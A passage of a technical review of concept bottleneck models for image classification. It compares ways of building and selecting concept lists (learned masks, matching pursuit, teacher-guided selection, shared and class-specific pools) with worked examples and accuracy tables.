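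Other entries are hard to check in a photograph. "Large feet for scratching in leaf litter" describes behaviour as much as appearance. "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species" requires a comparison with birds outside the picture. One concept, which begins "male mallards have a green head", names one of the 200 classes.

To test readability on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues showed crowd workers the four learned concepts next to four random ones from the same pool, using 100 different random sets, and asked which set would be more useful for classifying the pictures. The workers chose the learned set in 31.6% of judgements and the random set in 19.0%, and saw no difference in 49.4%. They somewhat preferred the learned concepts, but the preference is weaker than the accuracy gap on CUB would suggest.

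### Swapping the candidate pool

To test how much the source of the candidates matters, Yan and colleagues ran the same search on descriptions GPT-3 had written for the thousand ImageNet classes. They also used ChatGPT to build a pool for CUB, combining colours, shapes and body parts into 440 phrases such as "red round wings".

| Pool for CUB | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
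| GPT-3, written for the 200 species | 31.67% | 48.55% | 60.27% |
| GPT-3, written for ImageNet classes | 30.81% | 49.29% | 60.41% |
| ChatGPT, combined phrases | 21.66% | 40.28% | 47.46% |

The ImageNet descriptions work as well as those written for the birds. This may be because useful concepts are general. "White throat" helps distinguish many species, whichever animal GPT-3 was describing when it wrote the phrase. Another possible explanation is that the words matter less than the directions of their embeddings. A large, varied pool has some text embedding close to almost any free vector, and the classifier can use that embedding whatever the phrase means.

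The swap can't distinguish between the two readings because the ImageNet pool draws on classes that include dozens of bird species. Yan and colleagues chose CUB for this test partly because ImageNet's classes generally cover CUB's. The result shows that a good list doesn't require descriptions of the particular species, but that would be expected under either reading.

When Yan and colleagues asked GPT-3 for "useless" visual features of each species, eight concepts learned from that pool reached 19.64% accuracy, compared with 31.67% for useful features. When they asked for random features that distinguish birds, without naming any species, accuracy fell to 5.85%. That is lower than the accuracy of eight concepts drawn at random from the ordinary pool, so the pool's content matters when only eight concepts are used. However, a prompt without species names probably yields far fewer phrases,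 and a smaller pool provides fewer directions to choose from.

The ChatGPT pool's result could also fit either reading. Its phrases all describe birds, yet 32 of them score 13 points below the ImageNet selection. CLIP may fail to recognise combinations such as "red round wings", which would fit the first reading. The phrases also reuse the same few nouns and adjectives, so their embeddings may cover too few directions, which would fit the second.

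A better test would replace each animal phrase in the ImageNet pool with one about furniture, tools or vehicles, then rerun the search at 32 concepts. Accuracy should fall sharply if useful concepts are general descriptions of birds, but change little if only directions matter, as long as the new pool is equally varied.

Two further checks test whether the model's scores depend on what the words in the finished list mean. The first replaces "distinctive white throat" with a paraphrase such as "the throat is plain white" and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. A model that relies on the meaning should lose little accuracy. The second uses CUB's human annotations to compare photographs of the same species with and without a visible white throat. The attribute's score should differ between them if it tracks the throat rather than only the species.

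### Masks that switch concepts on and off

Free vectors can also select concepts without replacing anything. In the concept discovery models of Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, the concept list stays fixed and a learned mask decides which of its entries count for each image. The total for class *y* is

Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *W<sub>ym</sub>* *z<sub>m</sub>* *s<sub>m</sub>*,

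where *s<sub>m</sub>* is the image's score on concept *m*, *W<sub>ym</sub>* is the weight of the concept for the class, and *z<sub>m</sub>* is 1 if the concept is on and 0 if it is off. The probability that it is on depends on the image embedding *v* and a trained vector *u<sub>m</sub>*:

π<sub>*m*</sub> = 1 / (1 + exp(−*v* · *u<sub>m</sub>*))

The training loss adds a cost for every concept that the mask keeps on. With KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, it is

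*L*<sub>ce</sub> + β Σ<sub>*m*</sub> KL( π<sub>*m*</sub> ‖ α ).

Panousis and colleagues set both α and β to 0.0001, so the target rate for each concept is one image in 10,000. Keeping a concept on with certainty adds β log(1/α), or about 0.0009, to the loss for each image, so the model should keep it on only where doing so lowers the classification loss by more than that.

An on/off draw has no slope that training can use, so during training the models use a smooth version, the Gumbel-Softmax or concrete relaxation. It adds random noise to *v* · *u<sub>m</sub>*, divides by a small temperature and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. With π<sub>*m*</sub> = 0.7 and a temperature of 0.1, zero noise gives 0.9998 and noise of −1.39 gives 0.004. The values are almost binary but still change smoothly with *u<sub>m</sub>*. In a later model, Panousis and colleagues drop the noise after training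 and count a concept as on if its probability exceeds 5%.

The concept lists come from Oikarinen and colleagues. The results below use a CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder. The number of concepts turned on is the published share multiplied by the length of the list.

| Dataset | Concepts in the list | On for an average image | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 2 | 94.45% | 95.30% |
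| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 28 | 79.00% | 80.50% |
| CUB | 211 | 28 | 75.10% | 79.50% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 176 | 54.40% | 52.58% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 314 | 77.90% | 79.30% |

The masks shorten the explanation of each prediction, but the CUB model still contains all 211 concepts. Learning-to-search shortens the list itself. With the same encoder and 32 concepts, it reaches 63.70% accuracy on CUB, well below the masked model, which uses 28 concepts per image but can use a different 28 for each one.

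Learning-to-search discards its trained vectors after finding their nearest concepts, so the final classifier uses only scores on text. A masked model instead keeps its vectors *u<sub>m</sub>* and applies them to every new image, and *u<sub>m</sub>* doesn't have to match the text of concept *m*. In the pelican example at the start, "black wingtips" had a score of 0.29 and a weight of 40. Whether CLIP detects black wingtips might change that score by 0.05 and the total by 2 points, while switching the concept off changes the total by 11.6. The mask can therefore carry more information about the class than the concept score does.

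The accuracy figures support this concern. In one experiment, *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) cuts each CUB photograph into patches and scores the patches on concepts. Adding a mask that drops some of the concept scores raised accuracy from 39.05% to 59.62%. A linear classifier on the patch embeddings, without concepts, reached 47.80%. Dropping scores alone could hardly beat a classifier that uses the full embeddings, so much of the gain must come from information about the image that the mask itself supplies.

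Panousis and colleagues also compared the concepts that the masks left on for each CUB photograph with the attributes that annotators had marked. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The original masks scored 9.5%. If annotators marked about 30 of the 312 attributes per photograph, a mask that left every concept on would score about the same.

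The coarse-to-fine model, which first switches on class names and then allows only the attributes listed for those classes, scored 17.6%. Its agreement with the typical attributes of the species was higher, at 32.5%, which suggests that it often switches on attributes the species usually has rather than those visible in the photograph.

### How stable and how sparse the masks are

Willi and colleagues used the same kind of mask to detect generated images, with phrases about photographic style as concepts. Over five training runs, average precision (a ranking measure with a maximum of 1) stayed at 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.01, but the 30 most important concepts changed considerably. The average Jaccard index between runs was about 0.24, which corresponds to roughly 12 shared concepts out of 30. The list from one run is therefore only one of several that give similar average precision.

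Willi and colleagues also varied β. At the highest setting, the average number of active concepts fell to 0.2 per image, so at least four images in five had none, yet average precision was 0.84. The largest classifier weight was 51, up from 6 at the lowest setting. They conclude that the number of active concepts does not directly measure how simple an explanation is.

Semenov and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax differently in their Sparse-CBM. They insert a square layer that turns the CLIP scores on all concepts into an equal number of new activations, and a linear layer then classifies from these. A separate loss trains the square layer to make a few activations stand out. The classification loss updates only the linear layer, so the labels don't directly affect which activations stand out.

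On CUB, Sparse-CBM reached 80.02% with 926 concepts, against 74.91% for a version with an ordinary sparsity penalty. Stammer and colleagues list Sparse-CBM among the methods for compact concept selection, but all 926 concepts remain in the model. Each new activation can also mix all 926 scores, so an activation named "white throat" may depend on many other phrases. Both added layers are linear, and 926 is more than the 768 dimensions of the CLIP embedding, so the rank argument for random words applies here too.

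## Adding the concept that best explains the remaining error

Learning-to-search trains all its vectors at once, and it can still end up with six phrases about white throats. Other methods build the list one concept at a time and check after each addition what the list still fails to explain. Their model is orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. It approximates a target vector with a weighted sum of a few candidate vectors, as follows:

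1. Fit the target as closely as possible with the concepts chosen so far, using least squares.
2. Subtract the fit from the target. The difference is the residual.
3. Add the candidate whose embedding is most aligned with the residual, in either direction.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the residual is small.

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) describes each round as a search for the concept that best explains the residual, which is the part of the target that the current explanation leaves out. Before the first concept is picked, the residual is the whole target.

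### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a pelican photograph has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) and four candidate concepts have invented embeddings of length 1. Each concept's score is the absolute value of the dot product between its embedding and the residual.

| Candidate | Embedding | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "long yellow bill" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | already chosen |
| "huge yellow beak" | (0.95, 0.05, 0.31) | 0.79 | 0.03 |
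| "black wingtips" | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| "white feathers" | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The method first selects "long yellow bill" with a coefficient of 0.80, which leaves the residual (0, 0.6, 0). The beak was a close second in that round, but its score then falls to 0.03, and the method selects "black wingtips" next. Refitting both concepts gives coefficients of 0.58 for the bill and 0.47 for the wingtips. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.36 after the first round and to 0.19 after the second.

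The beak's score drops sharply because the residual is orthogonal to every chosen concept, including the bill. The beak's embedding is 0.95 times the bill's plus a small remainder, (0, 0.05, 0.31). The bill's part adds nothing to the dot product with the residual, so the score comes only from the remainder. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses the same orthogonality to remove unwanted concepts from a text embedding. LaBo needs a separate coverage term to avoid choosing near-duplicate concepts, which matching pursuit avoids through the refit.

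Some variants deliberately weaken this effect. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) adds a bonus for candidates that resemble the concepts already chosen, to make the finished description coherent. It also requires positive coefficients. Without that requirement, the third pick in the example would be "white feathers" with a negative coefficient, even though the bird is white.

### How the target changes the choice

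The algorithm can approximate any target. The methods below use the image embeddings, the labels or the outputs of a black-box classifier. An example with four photographs and invented numbers shows how much the choice of target matters. Each photograph has two concept scores, measured as deviations from their averages, and its image embedding consists of these two scores.

| Photograph | "open water" | "long yellow bill" | Label | Teacher's output |
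|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican at sea | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Pelican on grass | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Gull at sea | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Gull on grass | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1 | −1.0 |

If only one concept can be chosen, "open water" reconstructs the embeddings best, accounting for 96% of their squared length, but it provides no information about the species. If the target is the labels instead, "open water" has an alignment of 0, and the bill concept reproduces the labels perfectly.

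The last column comes from an imaginary black-box classifier, the teacher, trained mostly on pelicans at sea and gulls on grass. It relies mainly on the water and misclassifies the second and third photographs. When we choose concepts to match its outputs, we also pick "open water" first, with an alignment of 1.6 against 0.4 for the bill. Adding the bill then reduces the residual to zero, and the bottleneck makes the same two mistakes as the teacher. Labels are a safer target only if the training photographs include enough pelicans on grass, because when nearly all the pelicans are at sea, water predicts the label too.

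### Reconstructing the images

Gong and colleagues choose the concepts whose text embeddings best reconstruct a sample of training images. The selection uses no labels. At each step, their algorithm adds the concept that leaves the smallest total error after refitting, which differs slightly from picking the one most aligned with the residual. With *r<sub>i</sub>* for the residual of image *i* and *t<sub>c</sub>* for the text embedding of concept *c*, it is equivalent to maximising

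Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*r<sub>i</sub>* · *t<sub>c</sub>*)² / *z<sub>c</sub>*,

where *z<sub>c</sub>* is the squared length of the part of *t<sub>c</sub>* that the chosen concepts cannot reproduce. (For the first concept, the printed algorithm takes the largest error instead of the smallest, presumably a misprint.)

Dividing by *z<sub>c</sub>* removes much of the protection against near-duplicates. Suppose the pelican example had a fifth candidate, "wide yellow bill", at (0.96, −0.28, 0). It would score 0.60 in round 1 and only 0.17 in round 2, so matching pursuit would still choose the long bill and then the wingtips. But its small remainder, (0, −0.28, 0), lies on the same line as the residual, so refitting with it leaves no error, and Gong and colleagues' rule would choose it second. The coefficients would be 2.86 for the long bill and −2.14 for the wide one, which is hard to read as a description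 of a bird. A remainder is less likely to line up with the residuals of thousands of images than with that of a single image, but the algorithm rejects only candidates that add no new direction (*z<sub>c</sub>* = 0).

The objective would not exclude "open water" either. That is left to an earlier step, in which a language model rates every candidate from 1 to 10 for relevance to the task, and only those rated above 6 remain. The prompt includes instructions to favor features that distinguish between classes and to avoid unrelated backgrounds. Although the selection uses no labels, the pool of candidates already reflects the classification task.

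This selection method gave higher average accuracy across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB than random sampling or k-means, and its lead was largest on short lists. Accuracy nearly stopped rising at 300 concepts. Gong and colleagues did not test a label-based selector on the same pool, so it is unknown how much accuracy the method loses by ignoring labels.

Their headline accuracy is weaker evidence about the selection. The full method averaged 86.97% over LaBo's 11 datasets, 0.4 points below the linear probe. It computes its concept scores by matching pursuit on each image embedding, and their appendix reports at least 650 nonzero coefficients per image for a 768-dimensional embedding. With that many coefficients, the rank argument for random words nearly applies, so the accuracy should be close to the probe's.

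Nguyen and colleagues point out that a short sum can also be uninformative, since the sparsest explanation for an image of a cat would be the single concept "cat". They avoid this by arranging concepts in a tree of categories and replacing each embedding with the difference between it and its parent category's embedding. For example, "polar bear" minus "bear" may stand for something like white fur.

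### Finding what the labels still require

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents Res-CBM, which starts from an existing concept list and uses the labels to find missing concepts. The starting list contains general concepts and words that ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, links to the class names. The candidates for addition are nouns and adjectives from annotated image descriptions, so most are single words.

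The method first adds a few free vectors, like those in learning-to-search. Each training batch has two passes. The first pass trains a linear classifier on the existing concepts alone. The second keeps that classifier fixed and trains the free vectors, along with their own classifier, to improve the combined prediction, so the free vectors learn only what the existing concepts don't explain.

Shang and colleagues then turn the vectors into words one at a time. They delete one free vector and add a new vector *v*, which starts at the average embedding of the existing concepts plus some noise. Its initial weight for each class is its similarity to the class name. Training minimises the classification loss plus 0.1 times a similarity loss,

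*L*<sub>sim</sub> = 1 − (average of the *M* highest cosines between *v* and the candidate concepts).

With *M* = 5, this pulls *v* towards the five words currently nearest to it. With a smaller *M*, *v* tended to settle on the first word it came near, and with a larger *M*, it swung between words. Both lowered accuracy. The new vector doesn't start from the deleted one, so it is more a replacement than a translation, and training has to use the classification loss to find the gap left by the deletion again.

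The resulting vector may not match any single word either, because the similarity loss for a fixed group of five words is lowest at the average of their embeddings. A vector named "rough" might therefore lie between "rough" and four of its neighbours. Learning-to-search avoids this ambiguity by discarding its vectors and retraining the classifier on the embeddings of actual phrases.

In two of the paper's examples, "nectar" corrected a honeybee that the model had misclassified as a dragonfly, and "rough" separated hawthorns from peaches. Rough skin is visible in a photograph, but nectar usually isn't, so the "nectar" concept probably responds to flowers or to the bees themselves. A loss that rewards correct labels doesn't penalize this mismatch between a concept's name and what it detects.

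The table gives accuracy before and after the search, using a smaller CLIP encoder (RN50). LAD is a dataset with human-annotated attributes, and in the third column the concepts are CLIP scores for those attributes.

| Dataset | Before | After | Human-written attributes | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD, fruits | 43.56% | 66.24% | 59.82% | 73.93% |
| LAD, hairstyles | 14.29% | 38.62% | 29.82% | 49.24% |
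| CUB | 59.87% | 62.43% | 63.63% | 72.14% |

The search helps greatly where the starting list is poor, but on CUB it raises accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points, which is still almost ten points below the probe. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the use of common words, which rarely capture the subtle differences between species, and suggest a specialised candidate list. The labels can show that something is missing even when the pool has no word for it. On CIFAR-10, Res-CBM added only 10 concepts to a list of 237 and reached 88.03% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it added only 15 to a list of 372 and reached 67.91%. Both results are within about two points of the probe.

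OpenCBM, from Andong Tan and colleagues' *Explain via Any Concept* (2024), is closer to matching pursuit. It approximates a trained classifier's weights for each class with a sum of concept embeddings. If a class leaves a large residual, OpenCBM adds the concept nearest to the residual from a long list, and repeats this until the residual falls below a tolerance. This identifies classes that the chosen concepts describe badly. However, the residual counts every direction of the weight vector equally, including directions in which the images hardly differ.

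### Copying a teacher

In AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues use a black-box teacher as the target, a small neural network trained on the image embeddings. The candidates are the patterns of a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an embedding into a long list of activations, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the embedding by adding up one learned direction, or pattern, for each nonzero activation.

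AnyBottle's autoencoder has 8,192 such patterns and uses 12 for each small patch of an image. Stammer and colleagues train the autoencoder on web images, then fine-tune it so that the teacher gives similar outputs for the original and rebuilt embeddings. A pattern's activation for a whole image is its highest value in any patch.

Let *Y* be the table of the teacher's outputs, with a row for each training image and a column for each class. Let **c**<sub>*j*</sub> be the list of pattern *j*'s activations over the same images. A linear classifier on the chosen patterns, the student, is retrained in every round. The rounds go as follows:

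1. Fit *Y* by least squares with the chosen patterns and a constant. Call the residual *R*.
2. Take the 200 images with the largest residuals.
3. In each image, find the patches that strongly affect the teacher's output for the true class but not the student's. These are the blind spots.
4. Collect the strongest unused patterns in the blind spots, drop those found in fewer than three images, and shortlist up to 30.
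5. Add the pattern on the shortlist with the highest score, and retrain the student.

The score is

*s<sub>j</sub>* = ‖**c**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>T</sup>*R*‖ / ‖**c**<sub>*j*</sub>‖,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The product **c**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>T</sup>*R* has one number per class, so a pattern can score well by explaining errors on any of them. Here the vectors run over images instead of embedding dimensions. A near-duplicate is therefore a pattern that is active on the same images as a chosen one, whatever name it later receives. The constant in the first step matters too. Without it, a pattern active on every image could score well just by matching the teacher's average output. The reconstruction objective of Gong and colleagues has no such constant, so some of its budget goes to what all the images share.

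Selection ends when any of these conditions holds:

- No candidate passes the filters, or every score is below 0.001.
- The student's validation accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of the teacher's.
- Neither validation accuracy nor the share of the teacher's variance explained has improved for 10 or 20 rounds.
- The number of rounds reaches a limit of 300 or 500.

The method returns the list from the round with the best validation accuracy. On four of the six image datasets, a separate heuristic first adds one class-specific pattern per class, so up to 102 of the final 166 concepts for Flower-102 may come from this heuristic rather than from the residual.

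### How much the residual helps

Stammer and colleagues removed parts of the procedure in turn. The number of concepts varies because each run stops by itself. Each gap is the student's balanced accuracy (the average of its per-class accuracies) minus the teacher's, in percentage points. ISIC-7 has seven classes of skin lesion. The last two columns average the other five datasets.

| Selection | Concepts, all six | Gap, all six | Concepts, ISIC-7 | Gap, ISIC-7 | Concepts, other five | Gap, other five |
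|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 145 | −0.4 | 447 | −2.2 | 85 | −0.1 |
| Without prefiltering | 166 | −0.9 | 385 | −3.9 | 122 | −0.3 |
| Also without blind spots | 191 | −1.3 | 481 | −6.0 | 132 | −0.3 |
| Random | 231 | −2.1 | 428 | −11.7 | 192 | −0.1 |

The full method needs 145 concepts on average, compared with 231 for random selection, and has a smaller accuracy gap to the teacher. The two advantages come from different datasets. On the five ordinary datasets, random selection matches the teacher just as well but needs more than twice as many concepts. On ISIC-7, both methods need about the same number of concepts, and the full method's accuracy gap is 9.5 points smaller.

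Results on ISIC-7 also depend heavily on the pool, because no selection rule can find a pattern that the pool lacks. When Stammer and colleagues ran the full method on an autoencoder not fine-tuned for skin lesions, the gap was 12.4 points, slightly worse than with random selection from the fine-tuned autoencoder.

The stopping rule is also less reliable on ISIC-7. When Stammer and colleagues doubled the tolerance to 0.2 points, the validation gap grew from 3.1 to 8.8 points, while the test gap grew only from 2.2 to 2.5. They blame a weak teacher and a small, unbalanced validation set. A rule that compares accuracies on such a set to a fraction of a point is partly responding to noise.

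Stammer and colleagues state that a bottleneck selected this way reproduces any shortcut the teacher takes. One of the ISIC-7 concepts, which their automatic naming tool called "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", may be an example, since it could help match the teacher even if hair has nothing to do with the diagnosis. They argue that a short list makes such cases easier for a person to notice. This is plausible for the 34 concepts of Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, but less plausible for a list of 447.

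A poor teacher can also end the search too early. In a test on sentences from medical abstracts, the teacher's accuracy was about 28%. AnyBottle selected 23 concepts and reached 44%, while a linear classifier on the whole concept pool reached 71%. Selection probably stopped because the student had already matched the teacher. The student can become more accurate than the teacher because Stammer and colleagues train it on the true labels and use the teacher only to choose concepts.

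### Making every part of the list usable

Matching pursuit produces an ordered list of concepts, but the first ten do not necessarily make a good ten-concept model. In the pelican example, the bill's coefficient was 0.80 when the bill was the only concept and 0.58 when the wingtips were also included. A classifier trained on the whole list would keep the coefficient of 0.58 even if someone removed the wingtips.

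Nested dropout, which Oren Rippel and colleagues introduced in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014), addresses this during training. At each training step, the method draws a number *b* and sets every unit after the *b*-th to zero, so the model has to work with only the first *b* units. Ordinary dropout removes units independently, but nested dropout keeps a unit only when it also keeps all the units before it, so the most useful information tends to move to the front. According to *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (2020), a linear autoencoder trained this way performs principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in order.

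AnyBottle uses the technique more narrowly. The concepts and their order are already fixed, so nested dropout changes only the weights of the final classifier. The main text describes *b* as uniform over all lengths, but the list of hyperparameters gives powers of two plus the full length. For Imagenette's 34 concepts, this means 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 34. The first concept is present at every step and the last at one step in seven. The same weights are used at all seven lengths, so the early concepts need weights that work with or without the later ones.

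On Imagenette, ten dog breeds, and a mix of 20 animals and machines, at most 27 concepts gave 90% of the accuracy of the full list. ISIC-7 needed 135 concepts for 90% and more than twice as many for 98%. The number also varied between images. Two concepts were enough to recognise one gorilla with over 90% confidence, while a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95%. Stammer and colleagues don't compare these results with a classifier trained only on the full list, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy with few concepts comes from nested dropout and how much from the order of selection.

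## Class-specific, shared and partly shared pools

Matching pursuit and learning-to-search build one concept list for all classes, while LaBo builds a separate list for each class. The choice affects how often concepts repeat, whether a reader can compare two classes on the same concept, and how much work it takes to add a class. Some recent systems share a concept only among the classes it describes.

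### Six classes and three pools

Suppose a language model has written three concepts for each of six classes:

| Class | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Airplane | "two wings", "a tail", "horizontal stabilizers" |
| Bird | "two wings", "a tail", "a beak" |
| Deer | "four legs", "hooves", "antlers" |
| Horse | "four legs", "hooves", "a mane" |
| Car | "four wheels", "headlights", "compact shape" |
| Truck | "four wheels", "headlights", "rectangular body" |

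The three arrangements would store these concepts as follows:

- A class-specific pool keeps the table as it is. It has 18 entries but only 12 different phrases, because six of the phrases appear twice.
- A shared pool keeps each phrase once, in a single list for all six classes: "two wings", "a tail", "horizontal stabilizers", "a beak", "four legs", "hooves", "antlers", "a mane", "four wheels", "headlights", "compact shape" and "rectangular body". It has no record of which class a phrase came from.
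- A partly shared pool keeps the same 12 phrases and records the classes of each. "Two wings" and "a tail" belong to the airplane and the bird, "four legs" and "hooves" to the deer and the horse, and "four wheels" and "headlights" to the car and the truck. The other six phrases belong to one class each.

These records are only as accurate as the language model's answers. A horse has a tail, but the model's output here didn't include it, so the partly shared pool doesn't list the horse under "a tail".

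### Which classes may use a concept

"Class-specific" can describe where a concept comes from or which classes may weight its score, and the two don't always go together. LaBo, by Yang and colleagues, selects concepts for each class but lets any class weight any concept, so the airplane class can use "a beak" even if LaBo selected it for the bird class. AdaCBM also selects concepts for each class, but its mask lets each class weight only its own concepts.

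In LaBo, only the starting weights tie a concept to its class. Before training, Yang and colleagues set the weights between a class and its own concepts higher than the rest. When they used random starting weights instead, the factuality of the strongest concepts in their annotator study fell from 24.0% to 14.1%. Training alone evidently does little to give higher weights to the concepts written for a class.

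### One list for all classes

Oikarinen and colleagues ask GPT-3 about each class separately and pool the answers. To remove near-duplicates, they combine the similarities between concepts from CLIP's text encoder and a general sentence encoder, and drop any concept whose combined similarity to one already on the list is above 0.9. On CIFAR-10, this removed ten concepts, including "4 wheels" (a duplicate of "four wheels") and "a street" (a duplicate of "a road").

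The filter also removed "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" as duplicates of "a large body". GPT-3 presumably wrote "boxy" about a vehicle and "muscular" about an animal, and the remaining phrase doesn't distinguish a truck from a horse. The outcome also depends on the order of the list. If "a large boxy body" had come first, the filter would have kept it and dropped "a large body" instead.

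Near-duplicates become more common as the number of classes grows. Turning the filter off lengthens the CIFAR-10 list from 142 to 151 concepts, but the ImageNet list from 4,380 to 6,515. Without the filter, accuracy hardly changes on CIFAR-10 but is a point lower on ImageNet, where Oikarinen and colleagues suspect the longer list made optimisation harder.

A shared list lets a reader compare classes directly. In the ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both orange and lemon, while orange colours have more weight for orange, and yellow colours and limes have more weight for lemon. A shared list also helps with repairs. To correct a grasshopper misclassified as a cricket, Oikarinen and colleagues raised the weight of "a green color" for grasshopper and lowered it for cricket. Five such edits changed only ten weights, corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones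 wrong.

Other designs share concepts within one part of the model. *Concept Flow Models* applies the 0.9 threshold separately at each branching point of its tree, so the same phrase can appear at more than one. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4 to group the classes into broader categories, and has one concept set for the categories and another for the original classes. In the six-class example, the first set would separate animals from vehicles, and the second would separate deer from horses.

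### Descriptions arranged by attribute

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) object to shared lists in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* because a classifier can learn to rely on concepts that merely occur alongside a class, such as the jungle around a tiger. In their model, ALBM, each class can use only its own descriptions. To keep the classes comparable, every class has one description for each attribute on a common list. The list for CUB has 37 attributes, including size, head and beak.

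GPT-4o builds the list by summarizing the attributes mentioned in LaBo's concepts and writing any missing descriptions. This produces 37 × 200 = 7,400 descriptions for CUB and 55 × 1,000 = 55,000 for ImageNet, so although each class has a short list, the whole pool is as long as LaBo's.

Let *s<sub>c</sub>* be an image's score on concept *c*. A shared layer computes the total for class *y* from every concept in the pool:

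Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *W<sub>yc</sub>* *s<sub>c</sub>*

ALBM instead computes

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *W<sub>ya</sub>* *s<sub>ya</sub>*,

where *a* runs over the attributes and *s<sub>ya</sub>* is the score on class *y*'s own description of attribute *a*. A reader who wonders why the model preferred the pelican to the gull can put the two beak descriptions side by side, even though the classes have no concept in common. The price is that no class can use another class's concept as evidence against itself. A high score on "four wheels" can raise the car's total but can't lower the horse's.

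Limiting each class to its own descriptions probably removes fewer irrelevant concepts than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Their examples of misleading concepts in LaBo include "delivered to federal express in 1986" for the Boeing 727-200 and "national flower of Spain and Monaco" for the carnation. GPT-3 almost certainly wrote both for the right class, so the restriction wouldn't remove them. The attribute list may exclude some of these facts, but it still allows descriptions of the background. One of ALBM's three strongest concepts for baby back ribs comes under the attribute "Surroundings" and mentions coleslaw and baked beans.

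With 16 training images per class, ALBM averages 76.8% and LaBo 74.0% over the eight datasets where Zhang and colleagues have results for both. But ALBM also trains an extra input to the image encoder for each attribute, so that every attribute has its own image embedding. Across all nine datasets in the paper, these inputs add 3.2 percentage points on average, more than ALBM's 2.8-point lead over LaBo. The class-specific layout doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much, but these results don't show that it improves accuracy.

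### Merging concepts that respond to the same images

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a partly shared pool called PS-CBM. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give GPT-4o the name of a class and four varied training images, and ask twice for concepts.
2. Keep a concept if its four highest scores on images of the class average more than 0.20.
3. Compare the concepts by their scores on all training images, and merge those with nearly the same pattern.
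4. Assign each merged concept to all the classes of the concepts it replaces.
5. For each class, keep at most *K* exclusive concepts, meaning concepts that belong to that class alone.

The merging step keeps the concept with the most near-duplicates, deletes those duplicates and repeats. The result depends less on the order of the list than it does with the filter of Oikarinen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the deer and horse classes end up sharing "hooves" and "long neck", and the car and truck classes share "headlights" and "side mirrors", while "horizontal stabilizers" belongs only to the airplane class.

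Because the comparison uses images, it can distinguish "red wings" from "yellow wings" even though their texts are similar. Zhao and colleagues measure similarity as the cosine between two concepts' lists of raw CLIP scores. The weakness of this measure is that almost any two lists have a cosine near 1, because CLIP scores are positive and vary little. The merging thresholds are therefore set between 0.9996 and 0.9999.

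Suppose two concepts have the same relative spread *r* (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean), and their scores have correlation ρ. The cosine is then

(1 + ρ*r*²) / (1 + *r*²).

With *r* = 0.1, a threshold of 0.9997 merges two concepts only if their correlation is above 0.97. With *r* = 0.015, even uncorrelated concepts have a cosine of 0.9998 and merge. Phrases whose CLIP scores hardly vary can therefore merge regardless of their meaning, and the one that is kept is assigned all their classes. Subtracting each concept's mean score before computing the cosine would avoid this.

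Zhao and colleagues present partial sharing as a way to stop irrelevant concepts from affecting a prediction. However, their final layer is an ordinary sparse layer, as in the model of Oikarinen and colleagues, so any class can give any concept a weight regardless of the class assignments. The assignments help determine which images serve as examples of a concept earlier, in training.

### How much of the lead comes from sharing

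Zhao and colleagues also built fully class-specific and fully shared versions of PS-CBM. The partly shared version had the highest accuracy and the best score on a measure that rewards both accuracy and short concept lists. This is the most direct comparison of the three arrangements, because the rest of the system stays the same. Still, more tuning may have helped the partly shared version, since Zhao and colleagues chose *K* and the merging threshold separately for each dataset.

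They also compared PS-CBM with other systems on LaBo's 11 datasets. One of those systems is DN-CBM, which Rao and colleagues (2024) built on a shared list of patterns from a sparse autoencoder. In the table, the concept counts and the first two accuracy columns are for a small CLIP encoder (RN50), and the last column is for a larger one (ViT-L/14). The "recalculated" column is the average of the accuracies that Zhao and colleagues list for the individual datasets.

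| System | Pool | Concepts | Published average | Recalculated | Larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-CBM | Partly shared | 545 | 78.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| DN-CBM | Shared | 8,192 | 77.3% | 76.3% | 86.1% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Class-specific | 732 | 75.2% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Yan and colleagues | Shared | 873 | 73.4% | 72.2% | 83.5% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Shared | 718 | 72.9% | 72.2% | 83.0% |
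| LaBo | Class-specific | 7,900 | 72.8% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Res-CBM | Shared | 291 | 71.8% | 71.8% | 82.7% |

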